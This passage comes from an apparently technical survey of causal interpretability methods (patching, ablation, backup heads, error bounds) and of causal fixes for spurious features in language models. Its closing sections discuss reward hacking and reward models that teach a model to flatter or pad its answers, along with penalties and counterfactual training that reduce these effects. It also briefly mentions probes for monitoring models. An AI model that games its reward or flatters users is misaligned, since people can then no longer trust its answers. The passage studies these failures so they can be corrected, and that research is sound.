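Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that one kind of ambiguity is harmless. Suppose an analyst divides a network's activations, or a recoded version of them, into blocks of numbers, one for each concept. Another analyst may find the same blocks but describe their contents with different numbers. They show that an explanation still holds after any reversible recoding within the blocks, and after any rearrangement of the numbers, as long as the analyst keeps track of which numbers belong to which concept. Any other recoding breaks at least one explanation that could be built on those blocks.

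A version of their example with film reviews shows why mixing blocks causes trouble. One number records whether a review contains "festival" and another whether the opinion is positive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If we replace the first number with one that records whether the original two differ, the new pair still reveals whether the word is there, but neither number represents the word by itself. Deleting the word used to mean setting the first number to 0. Now it means making the first number equal to the second, so the operation depends on the opinion.

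Two teams that agree on the blocks can therefore compare their interventions even if their numbers look nothing alike. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right blocks or establish that only one division into blocks fits a network. It also doesn't rule out the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which spread the identity of the whole input over every number in a layer. Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea only in a small synthetic experiment, where interventions carried over from one learned representation to another with roughly the intended effects.

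### What to ask of a published explanation

Anyone who reads that a model uses a certain variable internally should look for the following:

1. The type of alignment map, the reason for choosing it, and the IIA with simpler and more flexible maps.
2. The IIA of at least one rival explanation that includes the suspected shortcut, measured with the same type of map on pairs for which the two explanations predict different answers.
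3. Results on inputs with new content, such as names, products or professions that played no part in fitting the map.
4. The same search on an untrained network and, where the researchers can afford it, on one trained to rely on the shortcut.
5. For a patch to part of a layer, the effect of replacing the whole layer and the effect that remains without the disconnected part.
6. A description of the inputs on which the explanation fails, with their share of the total.
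7. The number of algorithms, layers and locations the researchers tried, including others that fitted about equally well.

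## How an intervention can mislead and what each kind of evidence supports

Interventions are the best evidence about what drives a model's answer, but they also change the network under study. A patch can produce the predicted answer in a way that never happens in ordinary use, and removing an important part of the network can have no visible effect.

### Activations that no input produces

Suppose we plot the activations of two neurons for one class of inputs, and the points fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One input lies at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the run on the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping neurons can create such outliers for almost any shape of the cloud of points.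 Among convex shapes, the only exceptions are boxes whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

The researchers measure the shift in real models with the Earth Mover's Distance. Roughly, they match each patched activation pattern with a natural one so that the total distance is as small as possible, then average the distances. Their baseline is the distance between two sets of natural patterns. In language models with seven or eight billion parameters, three common methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), moved the activations further than this baseline.

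Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, for instance because the next layer's weights cancel it, but harmful if it switches on a dormant pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. The researchers illustrate the harmful case with a network that adds three hidden units and answers "A" if the sum is positive. Each class has two kinds of input. The patch adds the difference between the classes' average activations to the activations for a class B input, which should change the answer to "A".

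| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Class B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch works on both kinds of B, but on the first kind it works through unit 3, which is zero for every natural input. An analyst who looked only at the answers would think the patch showed how the network recognises class A.

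A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network has a third answer, "C", and a separate signal from the context. When that signal is 0.5, the patched input gives "A", as intended. When it is 0.8, the patched input gives "C", although every unpatched input still gives its usual answer. Nobody can test all contexts, so the researchers recommend reporting how far a patch moves the activations and trying it in several contexts.

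To keep patched activations close to natural ones, they add a penalty when training the rotation in DAS. For each swap, they collect natural inputs that have the values the patched activations should represent, average those inputs' activations, and penalise the patched activations' distance from that average. In a reproduction of Wu and colleagues' experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In a synthetic task, training with the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the rotation worked better on classes it had not been trained on. Rotations that caused larger shifts in training tended to do worse on new classes.

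The researchers say that a smaller shift makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. In their toy network, the average of the two kinds of class A input gives a sum of zero, so the network doesn't classify that average as class A. A penalty that pulls activations towards an average could therefore pull them towards something unnatural. The penalty also relies on the simple causal model to determine which inputs to average, so it can't correct errors in that model.

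### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a hiring model gives a lower score to any applicant it classifies as a woman, and one applicant's CV reveals that she is a woman through both her first name and a pronoun. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the score, because the other is still there. An auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but deleting both would raise the score.

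The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose neuron B takes the larger of the values of two other neurons, A₁ and A₂, which are both 1. Setting either to 0 leaves B at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers B to 0. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and compares it to two children throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so testing what would have happened without each rock in turn identifies neither as a cause.

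Running the test in the other direction helps, because if both neurons start at 0, switching on either raises B to 1. But if B takes the smaller of the two values, switching on one neuron does nothing, while switching off either when both are on lowers B to 0. An analyst therefore needs both tests, which Mueller recommends along with varied inputs that might separate the two causes. Testing combinations of parts would be more thorough, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT2-small's 144 attention heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. As a compromise, Mueller suggests building up a set step by step, each time adding the part that increases the effect most.

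Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parts that do similar work usually add to each other's effects, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. Mueller still considers it unacceptable to miss even a few causes, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. This is a particular concern for shortcuts such as gender, which a text can reveal in many places.

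### Causes that do not carry along a chain

Mueller's second problem is that even if A causes B and B causes C, A may not cause C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved it, since without the boulder there would have been no danger. In a network, A might raise B by 1 and B might raise the output by 1, while A also lowers the output by 1 through another route. The two effects cancel, so changing A has no effect on the output.

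If A causes B and B causes the output, we can safely infer that A causes the output when every path from A to the output runs through B and A can bring about every value of B. This is one sufficient condition, which Mueller takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Single neurons and attention heads rarely satisfy it because information can flow around them. An arrow between two parts in a diagram of a network should therefore be read as a claim about those two parts only.

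Dropping every part that has no measurable effect on the answer would be a mistake, though. Earlier researchers studied how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. They kept only parts that affected the final answer, so their diagram showed nothing leading into a feature for "the next item in a sequence". Mueller repeated the search with that feature as the outcome and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. An analyst who wants to know how a model recognises a festival review might similarly need to trace the causes of an internal variable before tracing its effects.

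### Backups in language models

Language models contain parts that compensate when others are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer could make another compensate, even in models trained without random removals. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual heads in the later layers of several models, but the compensation was partial, so removing a head still had a small effect.

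*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT2-small on the name task described earlier, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The model scores the right name 2.57 points higher than the wrong one. Removing the three heads that mainly write the right name changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

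To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each remaining head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them:

growth = (effect of removing the head when the main heads are gone) − (effect when they are present)

A backup has a large growth score, while a head that never matters, or matters equally in both cases, scores zero. The growth score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads they removed and not just on the amount of damage.

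The method needs a known set of main parts to start from, which is a problem under perfect redundancy, where removing parts one at a time would find neither A₁ nor A₂. Not every circuit necessarily has a backup, either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits for animacy (whether a noun refers to something alive) from four models and searched again. The second search found almost nothing, although it could have missed a backup spread across many parts.

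### What replaces a removed activation

Analysts who "remove" a part have to put some value in its place, usually zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on a randomly chosen input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these choices amount to doses of uncontrolled size. They compare a neuron's activation on a true statement with its activation on a matching false one. If m is the midpoint of the two, Δ is the second minus the first, and v is the value the analyst inserts, the dose is

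λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose equals 1 when the neuron keeps its original value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it takes the value from the false statement. Suppose the activations are 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. This reverses the signal the analyst meant to remove and doubles its strength. If the activations were 3 and 2.8, setting the neuron to zero would give a dose of −29.

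Ahmad and colleagues used controlled doses to study why other parts compensate. In four models that judged statements true or false, they changed the neurons that carried most of the verdict and measured how much other parts then contributed to the right answer. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution at dose zero, and γ is the slope of its response to the main neurons. Of 81 parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they opposed the main neurons' signal, and opposed it less as it weakened. On this account, the compensation after a removal comes from a reduction in opposition that was already present in the intact network, not from a backup that switches on.

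This account conflicts with Gong and colleagues' description of dormant backups. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in GPT-2's name circuit, and seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. That is good evidence against dormancy in those seven, but it leaves the other three unexplained. The 81 parts in the other models came from a list of parts associated with words for truth and falsehood, and all the verdicts were single words, so the proportion of brakes may differ elsewhere. Under either explanation, removing a part shows how the network behaves without it, which can differ greatly from what the part contributed before.

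### Error bounds for tests that may stop early

Results also depend on which inputs the analyst tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches on different inputs in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters found circuits with different parts, but that these circuits could replace each other. Finding two circuits for two sets of reviews therefore isn't evidence that the model processes them differently.

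Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that analysts state in advance which population of inputs and which population of interventions a score describes. The score, such as the IIA, is then an average over both populations, and the analyst can estimate it from a sample with a margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests n fixed beforehand, a standard margin is

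√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted probability of error. With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, it is 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.90 means a true value between about 0.86 and 0.94.

This margin no longer holds if the analyst checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good, because every look is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee's simplest solution divides the accepted error among all possible stopping points. The nth look gets

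δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

and these shares add up to δ however long the testing goes on. Putting δₙ in place of δ gives a margin of 0.095 after 1,000 tests, more than twice as wide, but the analyst may stop at any time.

A second method usually needs far fewer tests. For each candidate value of the true score, it simulates a gambler who bets against that value in a game that would be fair if the value were correct. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so the method rejects a value once the gambler betting against it has done this. It rejects wrong values quickly if the scores vary little.

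Asiaee tested both methods on simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. For one version, which kept 256 of 512 hidden units, Asiaee swapped some units between images and compared the answers with the full network's. The estimated agreement was 0.990 when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 0.689 when the chance was 50%. A report that this simplified network is "99% faithful" would therefore mean little without the swap probability. At the 10% setting, the betting method needed 64 tests to confirm agreement of at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method.

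The choice of score also affected the measured agreement. In another comparison with the 50% chance, agreement was 0.674 when the score counted only the predicted digits and 0.578 when it used the probabilities. This difference was larger than the margins of error could explain.

Analysts often want to focus on interventions for which an explanation seems to fail, such as swaps of particular units. Asiaee allows this if they sample the inputs as before, still draw some interventions from the original population, and weight each result by the intervention's original probability divided by its new one. Failures that the analyst sought out then count less, and the average still describes the original population. Focusing on suspected failures didn't reduce the number of tests when agreement was high; confirming the 0.90 level took 131 tests instead of 64. Searching many parts for the best result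 requires a further correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of parts, which for GPT2-small's 144 heads would reduce a δ of 0.05 to about 0.0003.

On GPT-2's name task, restoring three of the main name heads in a run with altered names recovered an estimated 96% of the model's preference for the right name, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97%. If these are the same three heads that Gong and colleagues removed with little effect, restoring them is almost enough to produce the answer even though they are hardly necessary for it.

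The error bounds don't protect against choosing the wrong test. For a network that relies only on the word "festival", ten thousand more random pairs would just narrow the interval around the task model's misleading IIA of 0.74. Asiaee makes the general point that the method improves the estimate of a quantity but can't show that the quantity answers the causal question.

### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

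Researchers often claim more than their methods support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Shruti Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026; a different Joshi from the "Titanic" example) sorts the methods by Pearl's three levels. A probe gives evidence of association. Ablating a part (removing it or replacing its activation) and patching give evidence about the effects of interventions, usually averaged over a set of prompts. Claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt are counterfactual.

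The running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, the analyst may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the analyst may say that this intervention affects refusals on the tested prompts. The analyst would have to rule out other pathways before calling the layer "the refusal mechanism".

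Joshi and colleagues argue that patching does not reach the counterfactual level because it lacks a structural model that specifies what else stays fixed. That seems too strict for claims about activations, because the network is itself a fully known SCM with no noise before the token draw. Patching a run therefore gives the exact counterfactual answer probabilities for that run. The objection does apply to claims about concepts. To say what the model would have answered "had it considered the request harmless", the analyst needs evidence that the patched activations represent that judgment and nothing else.

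The table combines their distinctions with the problems described above.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a concept from the activations | The concept is decodable at this place, on inputs like these | Whether the model uses it |
| Editing a concept in the text changes the answer | This kind of edit changes the answer by this much on average | Which parts carry the effect, and whether the edit changed anything else |
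| Ablating a part changes the answer | With this replacement value, the change affects the answers to these inputs | What the part stands for, and how much of the change comes from an unnatural state |
| Ablating a part changes nothing | The network can give these answers without it | Whether the part contributes when it is present |
| Patching a part produces the other answer | These activations are enough to change the answer in this setting | Whether the answer normally depends on them |
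| Patching a single run | On this prompt, these activations would have led to this answer | Other prompts, and the concept involved |
| Adding a direction to the activations steers the behaviour | The direction gives some control over the behaviour | Whether the model itself uses the direction for that concept |
| A simple causal model predicts the results of swaps | It predicts them with this accuracy, for this population of inputs and swaps, and better than the rivals tested | Untested rivals, which may fit equally well |

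Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of 53.5% could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. A typical case is calling the result of a patching study "the circuit" for a task.

The figure is rough. Language models did most of the classification, and when eight of them applied the same rules separately, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The rules are also debatable. They place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which is probably all that many researchers mean by it. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure measures the risk of misreading and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

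### Carrying a finding to new inputs or models

A causal finding is transportable if the analyst can justify applying it somewhere else, given the known differences between the two settings. For a single model with new inputs, the equations stay the same and only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose that inserting "festival" raises a classifier's score by 0.30 in short reviews and by 0.10 in long ones. If half the test reviews are short, the average effect is 0.20. On a website where only a tenth are short, it is

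0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.12

The calculation works only if length is the only difference between the two sets that changes the size of the effect. If the website's reviews are also in another language, the analyst has to test some of those reviews, because unfamiliar inputs may activate pathways that were inactive in every earlier test.

A different model has different equations, so reweighting cannot transfer the result to it. The analyst can reuse the hypothesis and the test design but has to repeat the interventions, even for a later version of the same model if training has changed its weights.

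Joshi and colleagues cite several failures to generalise, including edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that become inaccurate on new kinds of text. They argue that transportability theory could predict such failures, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this in practice. For now, analysts mostly have to test whether a finding holds on new inputs that differ in ways they expect to matter.

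### Is useful prediction enough?

Some researchers consider most of these requirements unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues attribute this pragmatic view to Neel Nanda and others, who propose judging work on a model's internals by its success on a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. On this view, a probe that catches harmful requests is useful whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. Pragmatists can point to chess grandmasters who improved by studying concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program, and to models that refused requests when steered.

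Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. It may not carry over if a different explanation would do equally well on the stand-in task but fail later. They mention that probes built on sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into a small number of features) lost accuracy when the data changed.

The pragmatists have a good answer to this, which is to test on changed data. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing of this kind partly solves the problem, and they praise a study of probes for monitoring Google's Gemini models because it claimed only that the probes detected what they were meant to detect. A monitor like this only needs to rely on association, as long as someone keeps checking its accuracy.

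Prediction isn't enough for someone who wants to change the model or explain a decision. A probe for "festival" might accurately predict a classifier's mistakes even if the classifier responds instead to other words that tend to appear in the same reviews. Removing "festival" from the training data would then leave the mistakes in place. An applicant who asks whether her gender lowered her score is asking a counterfactual question, which we can't answer from predictive accuracy alone.

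## Reducing a model's reliance on spurious features

An analyst who finds that a spurious feature affects a model's answers can correct the answers through prompting or train the model to ignore the feature. Researchers have proposed causal methods for both. The prompting methods borrow two formulas for removing confounding, but it is doubtful that either formula describes prompting a model with fixed weights.

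### Back-door and front-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment is the formula given earlier for a single confounder. If U affects both the prompt X and the answer A, then

P(A | do(X)) = Σ P(A | X, u) P(u), summed over the values u

Backdoor adjustment is named for the path X ← U → A, which enters X through an arrow pointing into it. The formula requires a record of U. Suppose a model scores job applicants, X is an applicant's qualifications, and U is the stated gender. The analyst can run each application once as a man's and once as a woman's, then average the two scores. If the scores are 0.70 and 0.60, the applicant gets 0.65 whichever gender was stated. Other clues to gender, such as the name of a women's college, can still affect the result.

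Front-door adjustment is for a confounder that nobody has recorded. It needs a mediator R that carries the whole effect of X on A and that U does not affect directly:

P(A | do(X)) = Σ P(r | X) Σ P(A | r, x′) P(x′), summed over r and x′

In the textbook example, a hidden gene affects both smoking and a disease, and smoking causes the disease only through tar in the lungs. Let half the population smoke, and let 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have tar. These are invented disease rates:

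| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Non-smokers | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The disease rate is 0.66 among smokers and 0.24 among non-smokers, a difference of 0.42. The inner sum averages each column over smokers and non-smokers, which gives 0.60 with tar and 0.30 without. If everybody smoked, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54, and if nobody did, it would be 0.36. Smoking therefore raises the rate by 0.18, and the gene accounts for the rest of the difference.

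### The chain of thought as the mediator

*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applies the front-door formula to language models. X stands for the prompt, R for the chain of thought, and U for biases the model picked up from its training texts.

1. Sample 40 chains of thought for a question.
2. Sort them into eight clusters of similar texts, and take the chain nearest the centre of each cluster as its representative. The cluster's share of the 40 chains is the estimate of P(r | X).
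3. For each representative, find training examples in which a model made a similar mistake. Show the model these examples with both the wrong and the correct reasoning, and have it improve the representative chain ten times.
4. Count the 80 resulting answers, weighting each by the size of its cluster.

The researchers tested three models on seven datasets covering maths, questions that require facts from several documents, sentiment, natural language inference and fact checking. The strongest of their three baselines was self-consistency, which samples 40 chains of thought and takes the most common answer. Causal Prompting beat it on every dataset, by 2.8 to 6.7 percentage points for Llama 3.

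The method also helped with texts altered to mislead a model, for example by reversing the opinions about aspects of a product that the question was not about. On altered sentiment texts, Llama 2's accuracy was 64.7% with the method and 42.6% with self-consistency. On the original texts, it was slightly lower with the method, at 73.0% compared with 75.2%. Weakening the model's reliance on a shortcut would produce this pattern.

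Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, adapt the idea to questions that come with supporting documents. Their graph lets the documents E affect both the question Q and the chain of thought C, which the standard front-door conditions do not allow. The adjusted formula is

P(A | do(Q)) = Σ P(c | Q, e) P(A | c, Q, e) P(e), summed over c and e

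To vary the documents, a language model picks five relevant names or other entities and proposes a replacement for each. A program then makes five altered versions, each with four of the replacements. On four question-answering datasets, the method beat seven baselines, including Causal Prompting. With the method, Llama 3 gave exactly the right answer 40.6% of the time on average, compared with 37.9% with Causal Prompting and 36.3% with self-consistency. When the researchers added irrelevant material to the documents for science questions, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with the method and by 4.1 with self-consistency.

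### What can the hidden variable confound?

Both methods assume that U affects the prompt as well as the answer. But in these experiments the researchers choose the prompt, so nothing inside the model can affect it. The biases in the weights are also the same in every run, so they can't act as a confounder. For a fixed model, therefore,

P(A | do(X)) = P(A | X)

Self-consistency already estimates this quantity, because the vote shares are the shares of answers the model gives to that prompt. If an irrelevant phrase leads the model to the wrong answer, the wrong answer is the causal effect of the prompt, and a correct adjustment would leave it unchanged. Likewise, adjusting for the reviews' source corrects the analyst's estimate of the word's influence, but the festival classifier still raises the score of every review that contains the word.

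Zhao and colleagues come close to conceding this. They note that the question stays fixed and that they never intervene on it, so they treat it as a constant and drop the sum over questions from their formula. A constant can't be correlated with U, so an adjustment has no correlation to remove.

Zhang and colleagues also describe U as a hidden concept or implicit line of reasoning that the model follows instead of its written reasoning. A model would have to compute this from the prompt, so the arrow should run from X to U. U is then a second mediator, through which part of the prompt's effect bypasses the chain of thought, and this violates a condition of front-door adjustment. Experiments often find such a direct path, as with GPT-3.5 on addition problems, although reinforcement learning may weaken it. If a model ignored its written reasoning entirely, the inner sum would be the same for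 every r, and the formula would predict the same answers to every prompt.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that U might also affect the reasoning. They defend the simpler graph by observing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step. That observation is just as compatible with a direct path from the prompt to the answer.

A hidden variable can confound prompts and answers in other settings. In a company's logs, for instance, a stored user profile might affect both the questions the software suggests and the answers the model gives. An analyst with only the logs would then have to adjust for this confounding, while one who can run the model could hold the profile fixed.

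### Other explanations for the gains

If there is no confounding to remove, something else must explain the higher accuracy. Causal Prompting gives the model a second attempt along with corrected examples of similar mistakes, which could help regardless of the causal graph.

One of Zhang and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. The inner sum of the front-door formula averages over prompts according to how common they are, so random examples should approximate it better than examples chosen for their similarity. Yet on algebra problems, switching to random examples lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 62.8% to 53.0%, below the 56.6% from self-consistency. The gain on this dataset therefore depended on choosing similar examples, which departs from the formula. On three other datasets, random examples lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the rest of the procedure must have contributed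 most of the gain there.

Clustering can also change the result by itself. In a published example, a merchant can buy jewellery for $5,000, with an expected rise of 2.5%, or gadgets for $8,000, with an expected rise of 1.2%. The jewellery would earn $125 and the gadgets $96, so the correct answer is $125. Of 40 chains of thought, 19 answered $96 and 18 answered $125, so self-consistency chose the wrong answer. After clustering, the representatives that answered $125 stood for 33 of the 40 chains, so the correct answer had already won before the step that the researchers describe as the causal intervention. The second attempts then reduced its weight from 0.825 to 0.755. If the 40 chains were the same before and after clustering, at least 15 of them counted towards an answer they had not given.

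Zhang and colleagues report that their method also beats self-consistency with the same amount of compute, so the gain doesn't come only from extra samples. However, they apply the adjustment only to questions on which the first 40 answers disagree by more than a threshold, and their main results use the best threshold for each model and dataset. When they applied it to every question in the language-understanding tasks, accuracy dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the examples, in which the wrong and the corrected reasoning usually had opposite labels, leading the model to change correct answers. This side effect doesn't follow from the front-door formula.

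The method with altered documents may have a simpler explanation. Zhao and colleagues estimate P(A | c, Q, e) by the share of answers that change when the documents change. That share measures sensitivity to the documents, not the probability of an answer. An answer that stayed the same with every altered document would score zero. Favouring answers that depend on the documents is a sensible way to stop a model from answering from memory, and it needs no hidden confounder.

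These procedures may still reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. An analyst can test this by treating the whole procedure as one system, editing the feature in the question, and checking whether the final answer changes less often than it does without the procedure.

### Training on counterfactual examples

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates preference data in which a hidden confounder raises both the quality and the length of responses, while people's preferences depend only on quality. A standard reward model trained on these data also rewards length, so padding a response raises its score.

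An analyst who can name the spurious feature can break its correlation with the label by adding edited copies of the examples to the training data. For the festival reviews, this means copying each review, inserting the word if it is absent or deleting it if it is present, and keeping the label. Each of the 1,000 reviews then appears once with the word and once without, and 50% of the reviews are positive in both cases, so the word no longer predicts the label.

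Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to do this without naming any spurious features. Their method, Crome, trains a reward model, which gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂ and predicts that people prefer the first with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A language model lists attributes that should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then makes a response better or worse in one of them. The better version gets the label "preferred". To teach the reward model what to ignore, the researchers also attach pairs of responses to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Since neither response answers the new question, neither deserves a higher score for being longer or better formatted. For a tie, the training penalty is

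−½ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

which is smallest when the two scores are equal.

On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences, a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B chose the preferred response 87.8% of the time when trained with Crome, compared with 81.2% with standard training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The largest improvement over RRM was on safety questions, from 74.7% to 87.1%. On difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six set-ups tested.

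The researchers also tested the reward models on inputs with paraphrases, odd punctuation or irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but most of its lead came from its higher accuracy on the unaltered inputs. Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy when the inputs were altered, and RRM lost 21.5%.

The tie labels may not remove a bias towards length. A reward model could learn to give equal scores when the responses don't fit the question and still favour longer responses when they do. The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that changing a relevant attribute leaves the spurious ones unchanged. But improving an attribute such as clarity can also change a response's length, which is partly why the researchers introduced the unrelated questions.

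### Replacing events with random letters

Another approach is to remove the spurious feature from the text before the model sees it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) applies this to logic and causal inference problems, where the correct answer depends on the structure of the problem and not on the events it describes, but models still rely on familiar associations. On the logic dataset PrOntoQA, GPT-4o-mini was right 83.5% of the time when the statements agreed with common sense, and 61.3% when the researchers had swapped terms so that the statements no longer did.

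In causality-aware post-training, GPT-4o-mini first identifies the events in a problem, such as "husbands set the alarm", and replaces them with placeholders. A program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder, so the letters can't correlate with the answers. The researchers then fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the rewritten problems with their reasoning and answers. New problems go through the same conversion before the small model answers them.

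The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning with written reasoning. CLadder is a set of causal inference problems, and the full training sets contain 90% of the data.

| Dataset and training set | Method | Common sense | Contrary to common sense | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 problems | Ordinary | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| PrOntoQA, 100 problems | Random letters | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
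| PrOntoQA, full | Ordinary | 100.0% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| PrOntoQA, full | Random letters | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| CLadder, 100 problems | Ordinary | 68.0% | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| CLadder, 100 problems | Random letters | 76.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
| CLadder, full | Ordinary | 95.4% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| CLadder, full | Random letters | 93.1% | 94.6% | 88.6% |

The PrOntoQA results are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models a shortcut that more data doesn't remove. On CLadder, where models had shown little reliance on common sense, the advantage of the random letters almost disappears with the full training set.

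Gui and Ji write that the conversion lowers performance by at most 3% on common-sense problems, but in PrOntoQA the loss was 5 to 12 points with 100 or 200 training problems. Some of that loss may come from removing the shortcut, since common-sense associations help on these problems. The three-billion-parameter model also depends on GPT-4o-mini for every new problem, so its results don't measure what it can do alone.

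Unlike adjustment at the prompt, this method blocks the path from the spurious feature to the answer, as long as the conversion doesn't leak the events. It works only where the wording is irrelevant to the task, so it wouldn't suit a model that diagnoses patients, which needs the names of the symptoms.

### Penalising a dependence on length or flattery

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty to the training of a reward model. They sort responses into groups by the spurious feature, for example by length, and compare the distributions of rewards:

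loss = preference loss + λ × (sum of the distances between the groups' reward distributions)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The unconditional version compares all responses, while the conditional version compares preferred responses with each other and rejected responses with each other. The two versions correspond to the two conditions that Veitch and colleagues derived from the causal direction between text and label.

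To test the method on flattery, the researchers built data in which "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With the standard reward model, for 92.7% of prompts, all 50 responses contained the phrase. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. The conditional version suits these data because the researchers added the phrase according to each response's label (preferred or rejected).

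The improvement could be much smaller than it appears from these figures, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If every response had the same chance p of containing the phrase, p⁵⁰ = 0.198 would give p = 0.968. The phrase would then appear in 97% of responses, down from 99.8%. The chance probably varies between prompts, so the real fall may have been larger. The share of all responses containing the phrase would have been a better measure.

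Applying the same penalty to gender, race and age roughly halved a score for discrimination in decisions about people, from 0.121 to 0.058 for the unconditional version. In each case, someone has to specify the feature in advance.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to reduce a reward model's reliance on spurious features. CausalRM splits the network's representation of a response into two parts, labelled causal and non-causal, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. Training also adjusts the representation to make a second predictor fail when it predicts people's preferences from the non-causal part. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.

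The training steps don't distinguish a cause of people's preferences from a reliable correlate, so they don't guarantee that the "causal" and "non-causal" labels are accurate. For example, if length predicts preferences throughout the training data, the second predictor could use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. The limit on information might remove some spurious features, but it could also remove useful ones that are harder to represent.

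Even so, CausalRM did well in a test with a planted feature. The researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to both kinds equally often. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

### How to judge a repair

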